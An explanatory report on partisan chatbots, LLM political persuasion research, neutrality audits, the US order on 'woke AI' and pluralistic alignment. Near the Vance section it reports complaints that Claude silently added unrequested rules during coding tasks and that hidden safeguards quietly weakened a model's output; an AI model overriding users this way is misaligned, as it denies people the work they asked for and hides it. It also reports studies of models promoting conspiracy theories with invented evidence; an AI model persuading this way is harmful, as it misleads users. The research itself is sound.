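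News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about a third of the American effect remained after a month, which would leave a little over one point of the 3.9. The most important result for partisan chatbots is that voters' preferences grew only slightly stronger when the chatbot argued for the candidate they already preferred, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study.

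According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest effect was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, a subject on which party loyalties are weaker.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Under typical conditions, the model moved people 9.4 points in the intended direction compared with a control group. A month after the first of the three studies, the researchers contacted its participants again and found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect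 remained.

Telling a model to provide many facts made it more persuasive than telling it to appeal to people's moral values or tell stories. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a community wouldn't need to collect personal data to make its chatbot persuasive.

The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to pack in information and 78% of the time otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models persuade. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it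 became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Small groups could use some of these methods. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, and had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Another model, trained on past conversations, picked the reply most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, which is closer to what most groups do, made no significant difference.

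Models influence users' political views only when they are steered to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the position of a model the researchers had steered. The same models had no detectable effect without steering. A mild lean like that of most mainstream chatbots is therefore unlikely to change many minds in one conversation.

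### Conspiracy theories

Radicalization often involves false beliefs about secret enemies, and chatbots can weaken such beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for accepting it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers added a correction file in September 2026 to the study's public dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs*, which now lists 2,044 believers with complete answers. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the approach also made people less convinced of conspiracy theories about Jews, as they report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

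The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then told a model to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale for models with their normal safeguards.

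| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the figure fell to 10%. Corrections generally left people less sure of such claims than they had been at the start. Enoch's users get no such correction, and the study can't show how long an uncorrected belief would last, because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled.

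An accuracy rule is only a partial defence. Under the rule, GPT-4o still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, apparently by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories and argued against them instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. So a developer can build a model that resists this use, but someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has no obligation to keep that resistance. In another experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed was about as effective as the standard one.

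Participants' politics didn't predict how much their views shifted. People who trusted AI more were easier to sway in both directions, while frequent AI users were harder to sway. All the participants were undecided, however, so committed believers or sceptics might respond differently.

The models that promoted a theory also made a better impression than those that argued against it. With GPT-4o, participants found the promoting models less adversarial and said they provided more new information. This suggests that users may not abandon a chatbot that misleads them.

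### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All of these experiments put people in a political conversation they might not otherwise have had. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 registered voters from three American states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one version of the assistant quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

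| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden arguments had about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation, mainly because the assistant rarely had a chance to make them. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The assistant's remarks on basic income were also short. People who had more of these conversations weren't persuaded any further.

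Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than a control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that secretly slants a popular chatbot through instructions alone may therefore lose customers while changing few minds. Velez and colleagues caution that training a model to persuade, or giving it biased sources, could have larger effects, and that even small effects could matter in a close election.

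This is better evidence about a captured mainstream chatbot than about a partisan one. People who install Enoch because of its politics probably ask it about politics often, so it would have many more chances to influence them. They also expect it to take a side. The assistant in the experiment argued against its users, whereas a partisan chatbot mostly agrees with its own.

### People who choose a chatbot they agree with

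The experiments don't transfer directly to ordinary use, mainly because researchers assigned people to a chatbot. A persuasive model can move a Harris voter towards Trump only if she talks to it, and few Harris voters would choose a pro-Trump chatbot. The biggest effects occur when people hear arguments against their own position, which a partisan chatbot's usual users seldom do. Those users start close to its views, so they have less room to move. Someone who already rates a statement 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points. That person might still become more certain or more willing to act, which an agreement scale wouldn't measure.

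In the experiment that let people choose a left-leaning or right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, He and colleagues also measured trust in the headlines. A correct verdict raised trust in true headlines by 1.09 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by 0.85. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 1.02 points. So people follow a chatbot they have chosen even when it is wrong. But the experiment lasted about 20 minutes and measured trust in headlines rather than political views.

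The closest evidence on the effects of agreement concerns sycophantic chatbots, which tell users what they want to hear. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people rate such chatbots, cites work by Steve Rathje and colleagues titled *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. A partisan chatbot holds a fixed position instead of agreeing with everybody, but users who share that position may have much the same experience.

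Partisan chatbots could also affect people by replacing better sources of information. In British trials with 2,858 participants, talking to an AI model about political issues raised people's knowledge as much as searching the internet did, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). A person who gives up ChatGPT for a chatbot that endorses conspiracy theories loses that benefit and a source that might have challenged their views.

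Accusations of bias may weaken mainstream chatbots' influence even on people who keep using them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT then tried to correct a misconception about economics over three rounds of conversation. The warning reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. If complaints about "woke AI" have the same effect, conservatives could keep more of their mistaken beliefs even if they never switch to a conservative chatbot.

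Some evidence suggests that a chatbot on the user's own side could have a moderating effect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that spoke for one of the parties. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations, either by speaking for the user's party and disagreeing with the user or by speaking for the other party and agreeing. Some users of Truth Social's search assistant may have had a similar experience by accident when it contradicted Trump. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), based on a reading of conversations with 336 participants, suggests that people with extreme views can become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them.

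On this evidence, a partisan chatbot probably converts few opponents. It is more likely to make people who already lean its way somewhat surer of their views, and to give them positions on subjects they hadn't thought about. This is an inference, since no study seems to have spent months following people who chose a partisan chatbot. A good test would be to recruit people who want such a chatbot, give it to a random half of them and a neutral one to the rest, and compare the two groups' views after a year.

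### Extremists who use chatbots

Most documented extremist use is consistent with audience sorting, in which the people involved already held extreme views. The people who shared tutorials for making models without safeguards were already on far-right forums, and GPT-4chan's bots posted to people who already wrote the way the bots did. Nobody measured whether the bots' posts changed anyone's views.

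The case of Jaswant Singh Chail is harder to classify. On Christmas Day 2021, he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he exchanged thousands of messages with a companion he had created on Replika, a commercial chatbot app. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023, a British court sentenced him to nine years.

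Chail had been trying to get close to the royal family before he started using Replika, and he was psychotic by the time of the break-in, so the chatbot didn't give him the idea. It may have strengthened his resolve. Replika had no political slant, and its replies went along with what he told it, as a general-purpose chatbot's can.

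## Whose values a model should follow

A chatbot that goes along with its user, as Replika did with Chail, follows that user's values. A developer who doesn't want this has to decide whose values the model should follow, and people who distrust the developer will want to influence that decision.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates the technical problem of making a system follow a set of values from the problem of choosing the values. He argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and build it in. People disagree deeply about morality, so even a developer who felt sure of the right theory would be imposing it on everyone else.

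He considers several ways of finding such principles. People from different traditions may already agree on some of them, such as basic human rights, even if their reasons differ. People could also vote on the principles, or use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might turn out to be either an atheist or a Baptist would probably reject a chatbot that ridicules either.

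Wikipedia's neutral point of view is a working example of such a principle. A Baptist and an atheist can both accept an article that attributes belief in the resurrection to Christians, even if neither would have written it that way alone.

### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). The table applies each form to the question of whether the state should execute murderers. The answers and the 60% figure are invented.

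| Form | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the range of reasonable views | Supporters think that some murders deserve death. Opponents answer that courts convict innocent people and that the state shouldn't kill. |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a viewpoint that someone has chosen | Told to follow current Catholic teaching, it answers no, because execution violates human dignity. Told to defend retribution, it answers yes. |
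| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | If 60% of a country's adults support execution, it answers yes in about 60 of 100 separate conversations. |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Somebody has to decide which views fall inside it. Wikipedia's editors base this decision on reliable sources, which is why they argue so hard over which sources to list as reliable.

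A community-tuned model is a permanent version of steerable pluralism. The distributional form suits simulating a survey, as CommunityLM did, but it would be strange in an adviser, since each user would get one opinion more or less at random. Sorensen and colleagues also found that post-training mostly made models' answers to survey questions less like those of real populations, so ordinary chatbots don't have this form of pluralism by default.

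### One neutral model for everyone

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe their chatbots as objective, balanced or even-handed, but they don't necessarily mean the same thing as each other, or as Wikipedia means by neutrality. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, June 2026) reports a Washington Post test that asked, among other questions, whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Google's Gemini gave arguments on both sides, and no other model offered one in favour. Wikipedia's editors would apply a different definition of neutrality and give the case for conquest about as much room as reliable sources give it, which is very little.

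The encyclopedias provide some support for a single neutral product. People with opposed politics have worked under Wikipedia's neutrality rule for over two decades, and its politically mixed teams tended to write better articles. But the rule works partly because anyone can object on a public talk page and change the text. A company can copy the rule into a model's instructions, but users still can't edit the model's answers.

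*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a 2025 paper by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, argues that no model can be fully neutral. Training data contains political leanings, users bring their own, and a moderate position is still a political position. For instance, a model that recommends a small rise in the minimum wage has rejected both a large rise and abolition. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* appears to summarize the same work.

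Fisher and colleagues think developers can still approximate neutrality. A model can refuse a political question, present all the reasonable views or label an answer as biased. They also suggest that a market with many models of different outlooks could be neutral overall, even if none of the models were.

Each technique has a drawback. Refusing is safe but unhelpful, and presenting every view can make a fringe position look respectable. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who spoke to Schaul, considers neutrality only one value among several and worries more about answers that harm vulnerable people.

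Neutral answers seem to be popular. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford asked 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to political questions, and people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. But Brookings reports that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. The findings may differ because people had different options. Most people chose the bot on their own side in He and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, which offered no neutral bot.

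### How neutral the chatbots are

Developers have their own tests of neutrality. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and grades whether it treats them equally well. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts written with five slants. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports that two Claude models scored slightly below Google's and xAI's models on Anthropic's test.

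For the Washington Post, Schaul asked six models more than two dozen questions that the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers had written. He limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results by model. The table shows them beside earlier versions' scores in Anthropic's test.

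| Model in the Post's test | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Earlier version's score for even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 89% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | Not listed |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | Not listed |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 95% (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

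The tests measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that writes equally good speeches for a Democrat and a Republican is even-handed by Anthropic's measure, but it may still give only the Democrat's arguments when someone asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy.

Google and OpenAI told Schaul that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. An Anthropic spokesman objected that Claude normally has more room to add context than the 30-word limit allowed. That objection is reasonable, but Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. Schaul also asked every question five times and found that the balance of arguments stayed fairly stable.

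Sorting answers into left and right causes problems on some of the topics, The Decoder notes, because the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, and presenting both sides would distort the facts. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, replies in effect that such cases are unusual. He thinks most political questions require people to apply their own values to the facts.

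The result for Arya is hard to reconcile with Brookings' earlier test, in which the same chatbot answered almost every question on two political quizzes as a conservative would. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. The results may differ because Schaul reached the models through a programming interface and supplied his own system prompt. If Arya's outlook comes mostly from Gab's instructions, this might have removed much of it. Arya was also erratic in the earlier test, changing its answer to 42.5% of the questions when asked again and sometimes scrambling the words, as in "agreeStrongly" for "strongly agree".

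Brookings concludes that demanding more conservative models and building conservative alternatives are both wrong remedies. It recommends better safeguards, more politically varied people to rate answers during training, and a shared standard that outsiders can audit. Its researchers also found that existing safeguards could be weak, since most of the chatbots they tested declined to give an opinion at first but picked an option after one or two reminders.

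### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

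The order applies only to federal purchases. Trump wrote in it that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how private companies' models work. But a vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

The order's only example of an ideological dogma is "DEI", short for diversity, equity and inclusion. Trump defines DEI broadly enough to include building concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism into a model. A developer could reasonably conclude that a left-wing slant is riskier than a right-wing one, although the rule applies to both.

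Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. An openly conservative chatbot might therefore qualify for the exception for visible judgments if its answers were accurate and its maker published its instructions, but one with a hidden slant would not.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), White House budget director Russell Vought explained how agencies should apply the order. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its tests, user guidance, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise. By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) was telling its contracting staff to put both principles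 into new orders for language models.

Vought doesn't set a passing score or name a test, so an agency would have to decide whether the models in the Post's table comply. The government's own chatbot, America.gov, shows why this is hard. It first contradicted the president about the 2020 election and then declined to answer such questions. The first answer fits the truth-seeking principle better, even if the refusal looks more neutral.

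In *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, Kevin Roose collected early objections to the order for the New York Times. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought that withholding contracts over disfavoured answers looked like unconstitutional pressure on speech. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the standard too vague for any company to meet. Officials involved in the order told Roose they had to stop developers from biasing the answers. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

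Roose suspected that companies would give in whether or not the order was legal, because they wanted the contracts. Brookings found little sign of this in the autumn of 2025, when only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. Most of the models in the Post's test the following June still leaned left.

### Vance's speech and the replies

Vice President JD Vance asked who AI systems "answer to" in a speech about the Republicans' midterm defeat at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. According to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he said that the makers of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were very secular and progressive, and would embed their worldview in every answer unless they became accountable to the American people.

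That is close to Gabriel's question. Vance is right that most leading chatbots lean left, but it is less clear whether their makers intend this, because much of the lean seems to come from pretraining. Dennis Petri, writing in Christian Daily International, thinks that most founders of large AI laboratories lean centre-left but that their politics are mixed overall.

Vance also said that Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. According to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, which compares news coverage, outlets repeated the story without further detail. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a similar complaint from the week before. The founder of a dating company wrote that Claude, while working on his software, had silently added rules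 to ignore users' skin-tone preferences.

Anthropic attributed some complaints of this kind to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. If that happened to the homeowner, the problem was more serious than a slanted answer, because the software would have quietly overridden its own user. But nobody seems to have published evidence about the homeowner's case.

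Vice President Vance called all this a threat to free speech, but his concern makes more sense as one about power. If most people get their information from a handful of models, a few companies can affect what the public learns without breaking any law. A chatbot that filters its answers doesn't stop its user from speaking, and the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Courts might even treat a company's choices about its chatbot's answers as protected speech, since the Supreme Court has upheld social media companies' right to enforce their own moderation policies. Vance wants Congress to pass free-speech protections for AI, but the coverage doesn't describe what they would require.

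Larry Ward, who runs a technology firm, agreed with the vice president in Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026). He blamed the bias on Silicon Valley programmers and thought companies could correct it by including a wide variety of sources and viewpoints, which amounts to Overton pluralism. In *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias* (2026), the writer Parker Molloy mocked the exception for Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it". Molloy has a point, because xAI's instructions to Grok are the clearest documented case of an owner changing a popular chatbot's politics.

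A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar accusations by citing a Manhattan Institute study that found Claude less biased than most of its competitors. This shows that Claude wasn't unusually biased, but it doesn't show that Claude was neutral.

### Rules written by the public or the developer

One way to make a model accountable is to let the public write its rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. They used Polis, an online platform that groups like-minded voters and is designed to find statements that all the groups support.

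Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of written principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the company's own list. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and their answers reflected similar political views, but the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test about social groups.

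The method works best where people agree. Participants were divided on whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so Anthropic left that principle out. But disputes like this drive people to build their own encyclopedias and chatbots. A list of widely shared principles doesn't settle what a model should say about abortion, except perhaps that it should be balanced.

The participants also had no power after the vote, because Anthropic kept control of the training and could have ignored the public's list. Editors on the Serbian Wikipedia, by contrast, could remove their administrators.

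The developer can also write the values instead of a community, as Anthropic did in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic explains its reasons at length instead of only listing rules. On politics, it wants Claude to be fair to people across the spectrum, use neutral terms and usually keep its opinions on heated issues to itself. It also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance to make a debating tool that argues one side.

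Anyone can read Anthropic's constitution for Claude and compare it with what Claude does, which isn't possible with unpublished instructions. Anthropic gave up its copyright in the text, so a community could fork it, rewrite the part on politics and use the result to tune an open-weight model. But users can't amend the official version.

### A model for each community

The argument for many models starts from freedom of association. A church can publish a catechism and run a school without giving equal time to atheists, and by the same reasoning can offer a chatbot that teaches its doctrine. Larry Sanger's proposal that Wikipedia allow several articles on the same topic, each with a declared viewpoint, rests on a similar idea.

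People who distrust large companies have a further reason to want their own models. xAI could change Grok's politics for all its users over a weekend, but no company could do that to a model that runs on a church's own computer.

The usual objection to community-tuned models is that people will no longer share the same facts. Brookings predicts that separate conservative models would further polarize an already divided public. Petri objects that progressives would have models mainstream laboratories had tuned for them, conservatives would have models tuned to their own "right answers", and neither would have a tool for finding out when they are wrong. He calls a worldview that someone can install with a system prompt "a costume".

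Petri's criticism fits some partisan chatbots better than others. A Catholic who asks Magisterium AI what the Church teaches about usury may be trying to find out whether she is wrong. Someone who asks Enoch whether vaccines work and trusts its answer is in a worse position.

The encyclopedia forks give some reassurance about shared facts, but mainly because few people read them. A fork would do more damage if a government blocked the original. This suggests that many community models alongside the mainstream ones are less worrying than one approved model with no competitors.

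A community might try to share facts with everyone else and differ only in its values. Hall's description of political questions suggests that this is possible in principle. A socialist model and a free-market model could give the same figures for the effects of a minimum wage but draw different conclusions. But present tuning methods don't cleanly separate facts from values, since political tuning can also make a model less accurate.

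### One model that adapts within limits

A single model could also adapt to each user. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as it could. But he said the real solution was personalization, because people mean different things by "neutral".

*The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (Kirk et al., 2024) examines how far a model should adapt to each user. Personalization can make a model more useful, especially to people whose needs differ from the majority's. It can also trap users in an echo chamber, expose their private information and make them dependent on the chatbot. The paper therefore proposes limits at three levels. Governments would set restrictions that nobody could remove, such as a ban on illegal content. Companies and other organizations would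 add rules for their own products, and users could adjust whatever remained.

Under this scheme, a Baptist could ask for answers from a Baptist viewpoint, and a school could block sexual content for its pupils. The model would still refuse to help either of them with a terrorist attack. A company could also require the model to give the same facts to every user, whatever the user believes.

Some chatbots already adapt, and no one outside the companies sets the limits. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), the political scientist Joan Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked about one of five topics and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

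- OpenAI's GPT took a position and adjusted it to suit each user.
- Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone.
- Anthropic's Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without shifting towards their views.
- xAI's Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

Every system went along with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain why some held back on abortion. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held their position whatever the user's politics. Kirk and colleagues' limits might produce roughly this pattern, in which models adapt on matters of taste but not on established facts. But models can also refuse unevenly, as the figures for Claude show, and a test that ignored refusals would miss this.

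Grok also guessed at views that users hadn't expressed. After a conversation about abortion, it adjusted its answers on gun control to match the user's apparent politics. A user who wants a second opinion may not realize this is happening.

The forks provide almost no evidence about personalization. Infogalactic planned to tailor its articles, but no established encyclopedia has shown what happens when readers with different politics see different pages on the same site.

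### Remedies for open-weight models

A company can correct its chatbot for all users at once. An open-weight model has many copies that strangers can alter, so remedies depend mostly on informing users and on the cooperation of people who distribute the copies.

The makers of a tuned model could disclose its training examples and system prompts, so that readers could see, for instance, which news outlets the examples recommend. But with some training data, readers would struggle to tell how it affects the model. Dry answers about economics, for example, shifted GPT-4.1's politics. Disclosure would be more useful if it included the results of tests on the finished model.

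Vought's guidance comes close to requiring this for government suppliers. An agency that wants extra assurance about a model can ask a vendor who has adapted someone else's model to disclose the system prompts, fine-tuning and filters it added. The guidance exempts models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, though agencies are still expected to check them before use. The guidance doesn't apply when a company like Brighteon distributes a chatbot to the public.

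Even when a company discloses a change to its model, users may not know when it affects them. In June 2026, Anthropic stated in the documentation for Claude Fable 5 that hidden safeguards would make the model less effective at certain tasks. Users couldn't tell when a safeguard was weakening their results. Anthropic apologized after an outcry, according to Pearl.

A public change log would help people track a model's updates. The best example to follow is Wikipedia's revision history, which let researchers separate Ruwiki's own edits from those it had inherited. A language model's log can't show changes sentence by sentence, because comparing two sets of weights yields only numbers, but it could list each version with its training data, instructions and test results. Timoneda's comparison of two versions of Grok shows why this would be useful. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted to both liberals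 and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. A single score for average bias would have missed this change.

Logs need careful upkeep, though, as Grokipedia's unreliable one shows. A log also covers only official versions, so it can't record changes someone makes to a downloaded copy.

Independent audits, which don't rely on the maker's word, are easier with open-weight models because auditors can download the model, examine it and repeat other people's tests without asking permission. Auditors also need the instructions and document library the model is used with. Otherwise, they might test a chatbot like Arya without the part that makes it conservative.

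There are too many models to audit them all, so auditors would have to start with the most popular ones. They can't observe private conversations, and partisans may reject an auditor they consider biased. Publishing the questions and having people of different politics score the answers might win over some partisans, but publishing the questions would also let developers train their models to pass the test.

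Sites that host models could require all makers to describe their training data and state any political purpose, and could remove models whose descriptions are false. These rules would be easier to defend than a ban on particular viewpoints, which would provoke the same complaint that led people to fork Wikipedia. Hugging Face went further in one extreme case by blocking downloads of GPT-4chan.

A host controls only its own site, so it can't recall copies people have already downloaded or stop them from sharing those copies elsewhere, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA.
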